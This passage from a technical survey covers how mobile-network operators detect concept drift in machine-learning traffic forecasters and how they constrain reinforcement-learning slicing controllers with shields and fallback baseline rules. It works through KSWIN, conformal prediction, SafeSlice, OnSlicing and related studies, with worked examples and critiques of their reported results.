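Kolmogorov–Smirnov windowing (KSWIN), the test that triggers retraining in LEAF, compares recent values with older ones. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) sets out the steps, which look like this for a series of forecast errors:

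1. Keep the n latest errors.
2. Take the r most recent of them.
3. Draw another r at random from the older ones.
4. For every possible error size, compare the share of each group at or below that size, and record the largest difference.
5. Raise an alarm if this difference exceeds a critical value.

The critical value depends on r and on α, the false-alarm rate that the engineer accepts for a single test. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

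D = √(ln(2 ÷ α) ÷ r)

*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), which introduced KSWIN, used n = 300, r = 30 and α = 0.0001. These settings give a critical value of about 0.57. If 3 of the 30 older errors and 21 of the 30 recent ones are above 2 Mbit/s, the difference is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6, so KSWIN raises an alarm.

The same settings determine the shortest possible delay. Even if every new error is larger than every old one, the difference reaches 0.6 only after 18 new errors. That takes 18 hours with an hourly forecaster and 36 seconds with one that forecasts every two seconds.

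The 2020 paper compared KSWIN with three older detectors, ADWIN, DDM and EDDM, on 16 benchmark streams. KSWIN found by far the most real drifts but also raised the most false alarms. It had the highest average performance but was the best detector on only four streams. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains that ADWIN compares the average error in an older and a newer window, so it can miss a change that makes errors more variable without changing their average. KSWIN can detect such a change because it compares whole distributions. It also assumes nothing about their shape, whereas the drift test in *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* assumes that a forecaster's losses on stable traffic are normally distributed.

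KSWIN is more likely to raise false alarms on mobile traffic. *FLAME* (2024) warns that periodic data and a large window make KSWIN too sensitive. If the model's error is recorded every 15 minutes, the latest 30 values cover seven and a half hours and the full window covers about three days. Every night, the test would compare night-time errors with errors from all hours, and might raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Comparing each night's errors with those from previous nights would avoid this.

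Of these sources, only Liu and colleagues tested KSWIN on operator data. They averaged the forecast error over all base stations for each day, which removed the daily cycle, but the errors for most KPIs still had a weekly one. They also tried ADWIN, DDM, EDDM, HDDM and Page–Hinkley, and judged KSWIN the most effective. They had no record of when drift occurred, so they could not calculate how many drifts KSWIN caught or how many of its alarms were false. They checked instead that alarms coincided with known events, such as missing data and the start and end of the Covid quarantine.

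Another limitation of KSWIN is that it responds to any change in the errors, including an improvement. It raised an alarm at the end of the quarantine, when traffic was returning to normal and the original model was becoming more accurate again. Before retraining, an operator should therefore check whether the errors have risen or fallen.

### Maximum cosine similarity to the training set

An operator can compare inputs with the training data without waiting for outcomes. *RANPilot* treats each set of KPIs as a list of numbers x and calculates its similarity to every training example xᵢ:

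s(x) = max over i of (x · xᵢ) ÷ (|x| × |xᵢ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when their numbers are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. For example, if three slices carry 8, 1 and 1 Mbit/s in training and later carry 1, 1 and 8, the similarity is 0.26. The formula uses only the highest similarity because cellular traffic varies so much that even normal traffic differs from most of the training set.

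The researchers applied this measure to traffic from the 20 minutes before the new cell opened and the 20 minutes after, divided into two-second intervals. They counted a similarity below 0.7 as a significant deviation. About 48 of the 600 later intervals fell below that threshold, which is the 8% of unfamiliar traffic mentioned earlier. They analyzed the testbed data after the event and did not use the measure as an alarm or compare it with other detectors, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

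The measure also ignores size. If the slices in the example carried 80, 10 and 10 Mbit/s, traffic would be ten times as heavy but the similarity would be exactly 1, so the measure would miss a crowd that could overwhelm the cell. Subtracting each KPI's average before the comparison would usually bring the similarity below 1, and a simple check for values outside the training range would detect the crowd directly.

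Because the formula keeps only the best match, a single odd training example can also hide a problem. If the training data include one faulty report, later reports with the same fault will have a similarity close to 1, even if the model never learned to handle them.

### Detectors that need no labels

*Towards Reliable AI in 6G* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) proposes two detectors that estimate whether retraining would be worthwhile before the new data is labelled. Both produce an expected-utility score U between 0 and 1, and a high score means the model should be retrained. They are designed for classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, so a traffic forecaster would need an adapted version.

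The first detector, CFPT, starts by running the new data through the deployed model. It keeps the most confident predictions and treats them as if they were true labels. It then trains a separate set of small decision trees for five rounds on the original labelled data, and for five more on the new data with the model's labels. After each round it records the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms or predictions that are right with the share of real cases found. U is the average difference between the two sets of scores:

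U = (1 ÷ 5) × Σ |F1_new − F1_old|

If the new data resemble the old, the trees should learn both datasets about equally well. A large difference suggests that the deployed model labelled the new data badly or that the datasets differ.

The second detector, TabAutoDrift, does not use the deployed model. It trains two neural networks. The first learns the structure of the new data without labels, then trains on the old labelled data. The second trains on the old data from scratch. U is the average difference between the two networks' F1 scores over five rounds. If the new data have a different structure from the old, learning that structure first should change how the first network learns the old data.

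The team tested both detectors on two testbed datasets. The first contained 505,000 Bluetooth signal measurements from 23 outdoor positions, and the task was to identify the position. The team split the data into an initial training batch and 30 later batches, ten of which introduced a new position. The second contained signal records from 8,492 wireless links, some with artificial faults. Five of its eight later batches contained faults absent from the training batch.

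| Detector | Position data: drifts caught (of 10) | Position data: false alarms (of 20) | Link data: drifts caught (of 5) | Link data: false alarms (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| CFPT | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DDM | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| ADWIN | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| STEPD | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Page–Hinkley | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The new detectors did best, but the paper overstates their lead on the position data. It reports that 60% of ADWIN's alarms were real (a precision of 0.60), but ADWIN raised six correct alarms and no false ones. Its precision should be 1.00, which raises its F1 score from 0.60 to 0.75, compared with 0.94 for TabAutoDrift. The paper also scores each decision by how much accuracy retraining would gain. On that measure TabAutoDrift scored 4.4 and ADWIN 4.0, so the drifts ADWIN missed seem to have mattered less than those it caught.

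CFPT's perfect result on the link data is hard to explain. According to the paper, the training batch for that test contained only normal links. A classifier trained on a single category can only output that category, so CFPT should have labelled everything "normal" and scored near zero. The paper does not explain how CFPT recognised the faults. With only eight batches, the result would be uncertain in any case.

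A check took 13 to 19 seconds on the position data, versus 4 to 5 seconds for the older methods. That is acceptable for an hourly forecaster but too slow for an xApp's control loop. Every drift in these tests also changed the inputs, so the results do not show whether either detector can detect a change only in the relation between inputs and outputs.

### Telling drift from a passing anomaly

A single strange reading does not justify retraining a model. In *GAN-Based Drift and Anomaly Detection for Open Radio Access Networks*, Gudepu, Chirumamilla and colleagues use separate tests for single readings and for groups of them. Both tests come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial traffic, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real traffic. By the end of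 training, the artificial traffic should closely resemble the real traffic.

During operation, a forecaster predicts the incoming traffic and the discriminator gives each predicted value a score between 0 and 1. The system treats a score outside the range seen in training as an anomaly and starts saving data in case it has to retrain. It also uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare every ten values with ten artificial ones from the generator. If the p-value is below 0.0016, the system declares drift and retrains the forecaster.

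With ten values in each group, a probability that low requires a difference of at least 0.9 between the cumulative distributions, so one odd value cannot trigger retraining. But the test distinguishes drift from an anomaly only by how long the change lasts. The experiment had one value every millisecond, so ten milliseconds of unusual traffic could count as drift, as could the traffic during a three-hour concert. An operator would need a window longer than the events it wants to ignore.

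The team trained the forecaster on broadband traffic from stationary users on the Colosseum emulator, then switched to users moving at 3 metres per second. It compared the GAN with two other detectors. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a new reading with the density around its neighbours, and raises an alarm only after finding unfamiliar readings in four consecutive groups. The error threshold raises an alarm when the forecast error passes a fixed level.

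| Detector | Delay | False-positive ratio | Missed-drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 10 ms | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| LOF | 50 ms | 0% | 3.4% |
| Error threshold | 150 ms | 1.6% | 3.3% |

The GAN is faster largely because its decision rule can declare drift after one group of readings, whereas LOF has to wait for four. The longer wait may explain why LOF had no false positives. A lower error threshold would have allowed faster detection, probably with more false positives, but the team did not report results for other thresholds.

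*Generative Adversarial Networks-Based AI/ML Model Adaptive Retraining for Beyond 5G Networks*, by Gudepu, Chirumamilla and colleagues, describes a related design that compares the artificial traffic with the incoming traffic instead of a forecast of it. On an Open RAN simulator, this design triggered retraining 10 milliseconds after a change, compared with 40 for LOF and 140 for an error threshold. Neither paper used operator data.

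### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's past errors into a range that should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. Suppose an engineer sorts the sizes of 99 past errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, the engineer takes the 90th. If that error is 3 Mbit/s, a forecast of 16 Mbit/s becomes a range of 13 to 19 Mbit/s.

When the errors are ranked by size, the next error can take any of 100 places among the 99 old ones. If each place is equally likely, the next error has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error. This assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. It doesn't require a good forecaster, but a poor one gets a wider range.

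Drift breaks this assumption, because errors tend to be larger after a change than before it. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and then double in size, a range built to contain 90% of outcomes contains only about 59%. Daily cycles can also break it, such as when the engineer collects the errors at night and uses the range during the day.

An operator can detect drift by counting how often outcomes fall outside the model's forecast range. In 100 forecasts, about 10 outcomes should fall outside a 90% range, with a standard deviation of 3 if the misses are independent. Twenty-five misses would therefore be strong evidence of drift. This check requires the true outcomes, so it is no faster than other error-based methods.

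Zhang and colleagues use an adaptive version that does not assume exchangeability. A digital twin predicts the network's KPIs, and the system adjusts the half-width of the range, q, after each outcome:

q ← max(0, q + γ × (miss − 0.1))

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss widens the range nine times as much as a hit narrows it. Link adaptation uses the same ratio to hold its failure rate to one in ten.

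If the errors have an upper limit, the long-run miss rate cannot stay above 10% under this rule, but reaching that rate takes time. In simulations with a 90% target, the range contained 84.3% of outcomes after drift and 85.2% with bursty traffic. These runs lasted only 27 to 35 decisions, and the half-width grew by at most 1.75 percentage points, while the larger errors required an increase of 3.5 to 9.6 points. A model that makes a decision every 15 minutes takes almost nine hours to make 35 decisions, and the operator most needs a reliable range during those hours.

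In a separate test with errors larger than any in the calibration data, the adaptive range contained 87.8% of outcomes, while a fixed range contained 74.6%. But an adaptive range can also conceal a failing model, because it may become so wide that it contains 90% of outcomes yet is useless for allocating blocks. The operator should therefore monitor the range's width as well as how often outcomes fall outside it. These results all come from simulations, but a testbed run with software-emulated radio had similar coverage of 85.2%.

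### Cases that separate the signals

The table applies the four signals to situations from this and earlier sections. The entries follow from how each signal works and are not experimental results.

| Situation | Inputs | Stated uncertainty | Errors | Service KPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic ten times heavier in the same proportions | Cosine similarity misses it, but a range check works | Confidence may rise | Rise if the forecast is too low | Queues grow |
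| More busy evenings of a familiar kind | Unnecessary alarm | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Phones download software at 10 p.m. instead of 3 a.m. | Normal until the first surge | Normal until the first surge | Rise when the surge arrives | Worsen if capacity runs short |
| An update halves all traffic readings | May look like quieter hours | Probably normal | Stay small | Queues grow |

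*From XAI to MLOps* notes that KSWIN can run on a model's inputs, but only on the assumption that any change in the inputs also changes how they relate to outcomes. When this assumption is false, the alarm leads to unnecessary retraining. For example, an increase in busy evenings could trigger the alarm even if the model already handles such evenings well.

The change in download times, the earlier example of concept drift, is the opposite case. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) describes running a Page–Hinkley test, which adds up small deviations from the average, on the input data. No test of the inputs can catch the first evening's surge, because their distribution stays the same. An unchanged model's outputs then keep the same distribution too, so monitoring them doesn't help either. CFPT has the same weakness, because its labels come from the old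 model.

An operator can treat an unusual input as a reason for caution and wait for errors or poor KPIs before concluding that the model has failed. It needs to monitor both errors and KPIs, because when an update halves the traffic readings, the resulting resource shortage shows up only in a KPI such as queue length.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that seems accurate in one cell can overwhelm the staff of a large network. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 cells every 15 minutes and each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 960,000 tests and about 960 false alarms a day. If 20 cells drift that day and the detector catches 18, the staff receive about 978 alarms, and fewer than 2% are real.

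The operator can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring repeated alarms or by pooling cells. These figures are part of the same illustrative example and assume that false alarms are independent.

| Rule | False alarms a day | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | 960 | Staff time |
| Require two alarms in a row | 1 | At least 15 minutes' delay |
| Test the average of each group of 100 cells | 10 | Misses changes in single cells |
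| Require alarms from three cells in a group of 100 at the same time | 1.5 | Misses changes in one or two cells |

Requiring two alarms adds little delay when drift is obvious. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting the drift, the average wait rises from 17 minutes to 35. For a subtle drift that each test detects only 30% of the time, the wait rises from 50 minutes to 3.6 hours.

The benefit also shrinks if successive tests share data. Two consecutive KSWIN tests have 29 of their 30 recent errors in common, so one false alarm often leads to another. If half of all false alarms recur at the next test, the rule leaves about 480 false alarms a day instead of one. Waiting until all the recent errors are new would restore most of the benefit, but that takes seven and a half hours when there is one error every 15 minutes.

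Several detectors wait for repeated signs of change before they respond. In *Adaptive Retraining of AI/ML Model for Beyond 5G Networks*, Gudepu, Chintapalli and colleagues count a group of readings as new if the local outlier factor (LOF) flags at least one of them, and retrain after a set number of consecutive new groups. In their simulator test, two groups were enough, and the alarm came 30 milliseconds after the change. In *Demo*, Gani, Dhruv and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule to forecast errors on a small network with software-emulated radio. Their system divides one-second readings into windows of five and raises an alarm when consecutive windows exceed an error threshold. If the error rises steadily, it switches to a stored model, and if the error jumps, it retrains. The demo reports a precision of 97.9% and a recall of 100%, but attributes both figures to the AI model, so they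 may not describe the drift detector.

Pooling errors across cells works best for changes that affect many of them, such as a faulty software update. Suppose an update raises the error in all 100 cells of a group by half the usual standard deviation. This is hard to notice in one cell, but if the cells vary independently, averaging reduces the random variation tenfold, so the rise becomes five standard deviations of the average. If the error rises by four standard deviations in one cell and doesn't change in the others, the average rises by only 0.4 of its own standard deviation. Liu and colleagues' citywide error series could therefore miss the effect of a newly opened carrier, which is usually limited to neighbouring cells. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* describes a system in which each base station has its own model, so a local fault appears in one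 model and a regional fault in many. But if an update reaches cells one at a time, a rule that requires three affected cells can't raise an alarm until the update reaches the third.

Zhang and colleagues limit false alarms over a whole period instead of in each test. Their detector standardises the gap between the digital twin's predictions and the measured KPIs, so that a normal gap z averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies a running score by a factor for each report. For a suspected rise of δ standard deviations, the factor is:

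e^(δz − δ²/2)

With δ = 2, a normal reading of z = 0 multiplies the score by 0.14, and a reading of z = 2 multiplies it by 7.4. If the alarm level is 1,000, four consecutive readings of 2 raise the score from 1 to about 3,000 and trigger an alarm. A single reading of 4 raises it only to about 400, and normal readings soon bring it back down. The actual detector averages such scores over several values of δ, because nobody knows the size of a drift in advance.

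With an alarm level of 1,000, a cell without drift has at most a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm before the next reset, however often the operator checks it. For 10,000 cells, that is an average of at most ten false alarms between resets, instead of 960 a day. The guarantee requires normal gaps to average no more than zero and large ones to be rare, so engineers would first have to remove any daily cycle.

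In a simulation without drift, the team compared this detector with a standard test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate. When the standard test ran once, after 5,000 readings, it gave a false alarm 4.8% of the time. When it ran after every reading, the chance of at least one false alarm rose to 51.2%. The new detector, set to the same 5% limit, stayed at 2.3%.

The drawback is a slower response to small drifts. With the alarm level at 1,000, the detector needed an average of 2.5 readings to flag a rise of three standard deviations and 68.9 to flag a rise of half a standard deviation. At one reading every 15 minutes, these delays would be about 38 minutes and 17 hours.

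The team also ran the detector on a software-based 5G testbed that reported KPIs once a second, and changed the traffic in eight runs. The detector caught five of the changes after a single report, along with an unplanned failure of the traffic source. It raised no alarm for the other three. In two of those, the twin had already adjusted to the new traffic, and in the third, the system was still rebuilding the twin after an earlier alarm.

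## Limiting a model's actions and falling back to fixed rules

An alarm alone does not stop a failing model from allocating resources, so engineers also limit what a model can do, whether or not they have detected a fault.

Suppose the policy in the example cell proposes 3 blocks for low-delay traffic when that slice needs at least 8. Engineers can guard against such a mistake in three ways. They can penalize violations during training, so the policy is less likely to propose this split. They can place a check, called a shield, between the policy and the base station to block the proposal or change the 3 to an 8. Or they can hand control to the baseline controller, which then sets every slice's share.

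A penalty only changes what the policy learns, so it offers little protection when an input is unfamiliar. Shields and baseline controllers act while the model is running, but each needs some way to detect danger.

### Why a limit on the average allows a bad hour

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward separate from the harm. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, define the problem for one slice over a day of T decisions as:

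maximize E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[(1 ÷ T) × Σ cₜ] ≤ C_max

The reward rₜ is the negative of the resources the slice uses. The cost cₜ is the shortfall in service as a fraction of the requirement, so a video slice that needs 30 frames a second and gets 20 has a cost of 0.33. C_max is 5%.

To train a policy under this limit, engineers move it into the objective with a weight λ, which gives the Lagrangian form:

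L = E[Σ (rₜ − (λ ÷ T) × cₜ)] + λ × C_max

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current weight λ and adjusting λ as SafeSlicing does, raising it while the average cost is above C_max. With 96 decisions a day and λ at 48, a quarter-hour of complete failure subtracts 0.5 from the score, the same as using another 50% of one resource. Until λ rises, a policy scores higher by letting the service fail if that saves more than this amount.

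A policy can meet the limit and still fail completely for an hour. With 96 quarter-hours in a day and a 5% limit, the slice's total cost can reach 4.8 per day. An hour of complete failure adds only 4, for a daily average of 4.2%. The limit also applies to the expected cost over many days, so nine perfect days and one with an average cost of 50% would just meet it.

The cost formula is even more lenient for a slice with a target of delivering 99.999% of messages. If only 95% arrived throughout the day, the cost would be just under 5%, so the slice would meet the limit while losing 5,000 times as many messages as its target allows.

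The limit can rule out an hour of poor performance only if it applies to every decision. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) calls this an instantaneous constraint, and calls a limit on the average a cumulative constraint.

### Correcting one action at a time

SafeSlice, which is unrelated to SafeSlicing, divides a simulated base station's capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming every 0.1 seconds. A separate model predicts the delay that a proposed split a would cause. If the prediction exceeds the limit ω, a safety layer finds the splits with acceptable predicted delays and chooses the one closest to the proposal:

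minimize ½ × |a′ − a|² subject to predicted delay(s, a′) ≤ ω

Choosing the closest split preserves as much as possible of the efficiency that the policy has learned.

Nagib and colleagues tested SafeSlice with familiar and unfamiliar traffic, and with the delay limit for gaming set to 10 milliseconds, as in training, or 5. SafeSlice had up to 93% fewer violations than the comparison methods. A Lagrangian policy did well only when both the traffic and the limit matched its training. A policy with the delay goal in its reward, but no safety layer, used the least capacity and failed to meet the long-term limit in every group of tests.

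A shield of this kind depends on accurate predictions. The delay model had a typical error of 4.4 milliseconds, almost as large as the tighter limit, and SafeSlice did relatively worse under that limit. The policy's state also contains each slice's share of the traffic but not the total. If all three slices double their traffic, the shares stay the same, and the last measured delay is the delay model's only input that can reflect the increase. The published algorithm has no step for cases where no split meets the limit.

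*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes DeRAN, a system with a two-stage shield that was tested on a live 5G testbed. The shield first corrects violations of limits that engineers can write as formulas. If a risk estimator then classifies the current state as dangerous, the shield repeats an earlier action that it has verified. DeRAN also replaces the neural network with short formulas and if-then rules that engineers can inspect. This replacement lowered the reward to 78% of the original policy's for slicing and 87% for handovers.

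A shield can also corrupt later training. If the policy proposes 3 blocks and the shield applies 8, a short queue afterwards is evidence in favour of 8. If that result were logged under 3, the policy would learn to repeat its mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends recording both actions and learning from the one that took effect.

### Operator rules written in logic

Engineers can also build a shield from explicit rules. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, an Ericsson-led team, did this for antenna tilt. The operator writes a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The system then works as follows:

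1. It records states, actions and next states while a policy trains in a simulator.
2. It keeps only the measurements that the rule mentions and divides each into bands. Three measurements with ten bands each give 1,000 possible states, while 15 would give 10¹⁵.
3. It estimates how often each action leads from one state to another, which produces a finite model of the network.
4. It translates the opposite of the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that recognises any sequence of events that breaks the rule.
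5. It combines the automaton with the finite model and searches for paths that lead to a violation. This step is called model checking.
6. While the policy runs, the shield blocks any action with a 10% or greater chance of starting such a path.

In a simulation with 21 cells and 2,000 users, a shield with one rule raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6%. Total reward also rose by 68%, so the shield did not reduce performance. The paper also reports that unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. This is a 36% reduction, but the percentages imply 23%, so the two results probably come from different rules or from runs of different lengths. Many unsafe states remained in both results. The team suggests a stricter threshold than 10%, which would block more actions.

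The rules can also be wrong. As worded, the first rule forbids signal-to-noise ratio, coverage and quality from degrading together, which would allow one of them to degrade alone, but the printed formula requires all three to be good at all times. Another rule is worded to forbid an antenna from ever overshooting, meaning sending its signal too far into other cells, but its formula requires only that the antenna is not overshooting at some point. A shield that enforced this formula correctly could still allow hours of overshooting. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) similarly criticizes another Open RAN shield for ensuring compliance only with its own set of rules.

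If a rule is too strict, no sequence of actions satisfies it, so the shield has no safe action to allow. Nikou and colleagues loosened such rules by trial and error.

### When the finite model is out of date

Like SPIBB, model checking relies on data that may no longer describe the network. Suppose the finite model's data contain 200 cases of tilting an antenna down from a certain state, and coverage became poor in 8 of them. The estimated risk is 4%, so the shield permits the action. A neighbouring site then closes, and the true risk rises to 30%.

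If nobody updates the model, the shield will keep permitting the action. If the system adds each new outcome to the old data, the estimate reaches 10% only after another 60 tilts, about 18 of which leave users with poor coverage. The shield can take even longer to stop blocking an action that has become safe, because the policy cannot try the action and so collects no new data to correct the estimate. Nikou and colleagues leave both real-time model checking and measures of confidence in the finite model to future work.

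*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) proposes a way to detect outdated rules. The system learns rules, such as how bandwidth relates to throughput, from past KPIs. A language model chooses among possible changes to the network, but the system applies a change only if cautious predictions meet the SLA and the change is consistent with the rules. The system then compares the measured results with the rules and, in the simulated version, rebuilds the rules if at least three of the last ten results contradict them.

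SlicePlanner also checks each change after making it. On the testbed, it waits 10 seconds, then restores the previous setting if the struggling user's service has not improved or the other slice's performance has worsened. The table shows how often simulated slices missed their delay limits.

| Method | Broadband slice | Low-delay slice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | 38.2% | 41.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 13.4% |
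| SlicePlanner without learned rules | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| SlicePlanner without checks after each change | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Full SlicePlanner | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Each safeguard removed roughly 40% of the violations that remained without it. The reduction of "up to 86%" in the paper's abstract comes from this simulation, although the abstract mentions it alongside the over-the-air tests. Those tests used a testbed with only two user devices. They also favoured the full system, but they measured packet loss, variation in delay, and throughput.

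Ten seconds is a long wait for some services. In the earlier surge example, the delay reached 2.2 seconds within that time.

### OnSlicing: switching before the allowance runs out

OnSlicing combines a Lagrangian penalty with a switch to a baseline controller. Each slice has its own learned policy, or agent, which sets the slice's radio bandwidth, network links, and share of a server's processing power and memory. The baseline controller uses the smallest allocation that met each slice's requirement at different traffic levels in offline tests.

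Liu and colleagues first trained each agent to copy the baseline's allocations, because an agent that learned from scratch initially performed worse than the baseline. An agent that learned from scratch with a fixed penalty for violations broke the SLA more than 30% of the time at some points in training.

While an agent learns by trial, a second neural network predicts the cost that would accumulate if the baseline took over now and ran until the end of the day. It outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The baseline takes over for the rest of the day if:

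cost so far + μ + η × σ ≥ T × C_max

The engineer chooses η, and a higher value makes the system switch to the baseline earlier. Suppose the cost so far is 2.5, μ is 1, σ is 0.4 and η is 2. The total is 2.5 + 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 4.3, which is below the allowance of 4.8, so the agent stays in control. If the next quarter-hour adds a cost of 0.6 and the prediction stays the same, the total reaches 4.9 and the baseline takes over. A quarter-hour can add at most 1 to the cost, so a margin η × σ of 1 would cover even a complete failure just before the switch, provided that μ is accurate.

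The agent trains only on data from the part of the day when it was in control. Including the later actions would make training unstable because the baseline chose them.

Several agents may together request more of a resource than the network has. When this happens, OnSlicing raises an internal penalty for using that resource, and each agent revises its request to balance the penalty, the expected harm to its service, and the distance from its original request. This process took 1.8 rounds on average.

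The testbed had 4G and 5G base stations, a core network, a server and three smartphones in a cage that blocked outside signals. One slice recognised objects in camera images within 500 milliseconds, another streamed video at 30 frames a second, and the third sent remote-control messages. Traffic followed Telecom Italia's records from the province of Trento, scaled to suit the equipment.

The team compressed each quarter-hour into five seconds. Agents usually settled within 100,000 decisions, which would take up to six days on the testbed but almost three years in real time. Starting with an agent that copies the baseline makes this wait more tolerable, but an operator would still have to wait much longer than the team did for the full savings.

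### What the switch contributed

The table shows average resource use and SLA violations. A slice violates its SLA when its average cost exceeds 5%. OnRL is an earlier system for video calls that the team adapted to slicing.

| Method | When measured | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | During learning | 29.1% | 0.06% |
| Switch without prediction | During learning | 30.8% | 0.33% |
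| No switch | During learning | 29.6% | 2.94% |
| Noise added to the prediction | During learning | 52.9% | 1.03% |
| OnSlicing | After learning | 20.2% | 0% |
| Excess requests scaled down, no prices | After learning | 18.2% | 3.66% |
| Adapted OnRL | After learning | 23.1% | 15.40% |
| Baseline controller | Not a learned method | 52.2% | 0% |

Switching to a baseline accounted for most of the reduction in violations, lowering the rate from 2.94% to 0.33%. Adding prediction lowered it further to 0.06%. The version without prediction switched once the accumulated cost exceeded the limit. If the limit were the whole day's allowance, the day would already have counted as a violation by the time of the switch, so this version probably compared the average cost so far with 5%.

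The abstract reports a 61.3% saving over the baseline together with the 0.06% violation rate, but these figures describe different periods. The saving was 61.3% after learning and about 44% during it. It is also an equally weighted average across six kinds of resource, so it does not mean that the slices needed 61% less radio capacity. The baseline used 52% of resources without any violations, so it may have allocated more than the slices needed. The team did not test whether engineers could have safely reduced its allocations.

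The zero violation rate after learning does not rule out bad hours, because an hour of complete failure fits within the daily allowance. Switching to fixed rules cannot add capacity. In a separate test at a fixed, low transmission rate, violations averaged zero on 5G but 0.66% on 4G, because the available 4G bandwidth could not carry peak traffic.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2022), a follow-up article by the same researchers, describes a switch that checks each decision separately. Violations were "as high as 15%" without the switch and about 1% with it. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, because a violation in this article is any single decision that breaks the limit, while in OnSlicing it is a daily average that does so. The 15% is also a peak rather than an average.

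The two designs treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OnSlicing adds the predictor's uncertainty to the expected cost, so it switches away from the learned policy earlier when that uncertainty is high. The 2022 design switches only when it predicts a violation "with high confidence", so it would leave the learned policy in control on an unfamiliar input, where confidence should be low.

### Does a fallback make deployment safe?

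OnSlicing's low violation rate supports the argument that a learned manager can do little harm if the operator can always return to rules that worked before. But that result came from a network with three phones and a baseline that had just passed its tests.

The baseline can become outdated while the learned manager is in control. Engineers may have tuned it before new carriers opened or a new service became popular, and nobody will notice the problem while the baseline is idle. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes a controller that returns to the most recently vetted policy when its language model fails to respond in time. This fallback stays current only if the operator keeps vetting policies. The paper also warns that evidence from a digital twin can become stale when traffic changes quickly, so an outdated policy may pass testing on the twin. Running the baseline regularly in a few cells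 would test it on current traffic.

The switch can also come too late. In one OnSlicing example, the baseline took over the video slice only after a spike in violations, and the team notes that inaccurate predictions in unfamiliar states can delay the switch. Nagib and colleagues add that OnSlicing's baseline searches over many allocations, which is too slow for real-time control. An operator could run that search in advance and store the answers, but only for traffic levels it had anticipated. *xTRUCE* (2026), which resolves conflicts between xApps, always keeps a verified action ready. On an over-the-air testbed it issued a safe action every 100 milliseconds, even when its calculations ran late, but this doesn't help a system recognize sooner that something is wrong.

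Recognition is hardest when inputs are unfamiliar to both the predictor and the policy. In the noise test, a bad predictor raised resource use to the baseline's level without matching its reliability, and violations were 17 times as frequent as with the normal predictor. One remedy is to widen the safety margin when predictions are uncertain, as OnSlicing does. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* describes a similar method by Tuerxun and Nakao, which estimates the range of likely KPIs during operation. But a model's estimated uncertainty can be low even when its prediction is wrong, so the operator also needs a trigger that depends on measured service, such as a limit on queue length. SlicePlanner's check after each change works this way.

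The system can also switch repeatedly between the learned manager and the baseline. Suppose traffic is 19 Mbit/s and the slice from the earlier worked example gets 36 blocks under the learned manager and 40 under the baseline. The queue then grows by 1 Mbit per second under the learned manager and shrinks by 1 Mbit per second under the baseline. If the system switches to the baseline when the queue reaches 1.5 Mbit and switches back when the queue is empty, it switches every 1.5 seconds.

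OnSlicing avoids this by leaving the baseline in control until the end of the day, which can mean many hours of higher resource use. SlicePlanner records each change it reverses as evidence against trying that change again. Waiting for a minute of good service before returning control to the model would only slow the cycle, because good service under the baseline does not show that the model has recovered. A better test is to let the model keep proposing allocations without applying them. As long as it proposes 36 blocks for traffic that needs 38, the baseline should stay in control.

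The last difficulty arises when many slices or cells switch to the baseline at once, for instance after a faulty software update. Suppose 100 slices share a group of servers with 3,000 units of capacity, and each slice needs 20 units under its learned manager and 52 under the baseline, in line with OnSlicing's averages. With every slice under its learned manager, 1,000 units are spare. Each slice that switches needs another 32 units, so only 31 can switch before capacity runs out. If all 100 switched, they would need 5,200 units.

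The OnSlicing baseline responds to such a shortage by scaling down every request. Scaling down the learned agents' requests in this way raised violations from zero to 3.66%. Internal prices would direct scarce capacity to the slices that need it most, but the baseline does not use them. When xApps' targets are not all achievable, *xTRUCE* relaxes some of them according to the operator's priorities, and the same approach could decide which slices get their full baseline allocation. Otherwise the operator has to keep enough capacity in reserve for many slices switching to the baseline at once, which loses part of the saving that justified the learned manager.

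## Releasing, watching and withdrawing models in a live network

An operator that replaces every model at once may later have to return all slices to fixed rules together. In a staged release, the operator reduces this risk by trying a new version in a few cells first.

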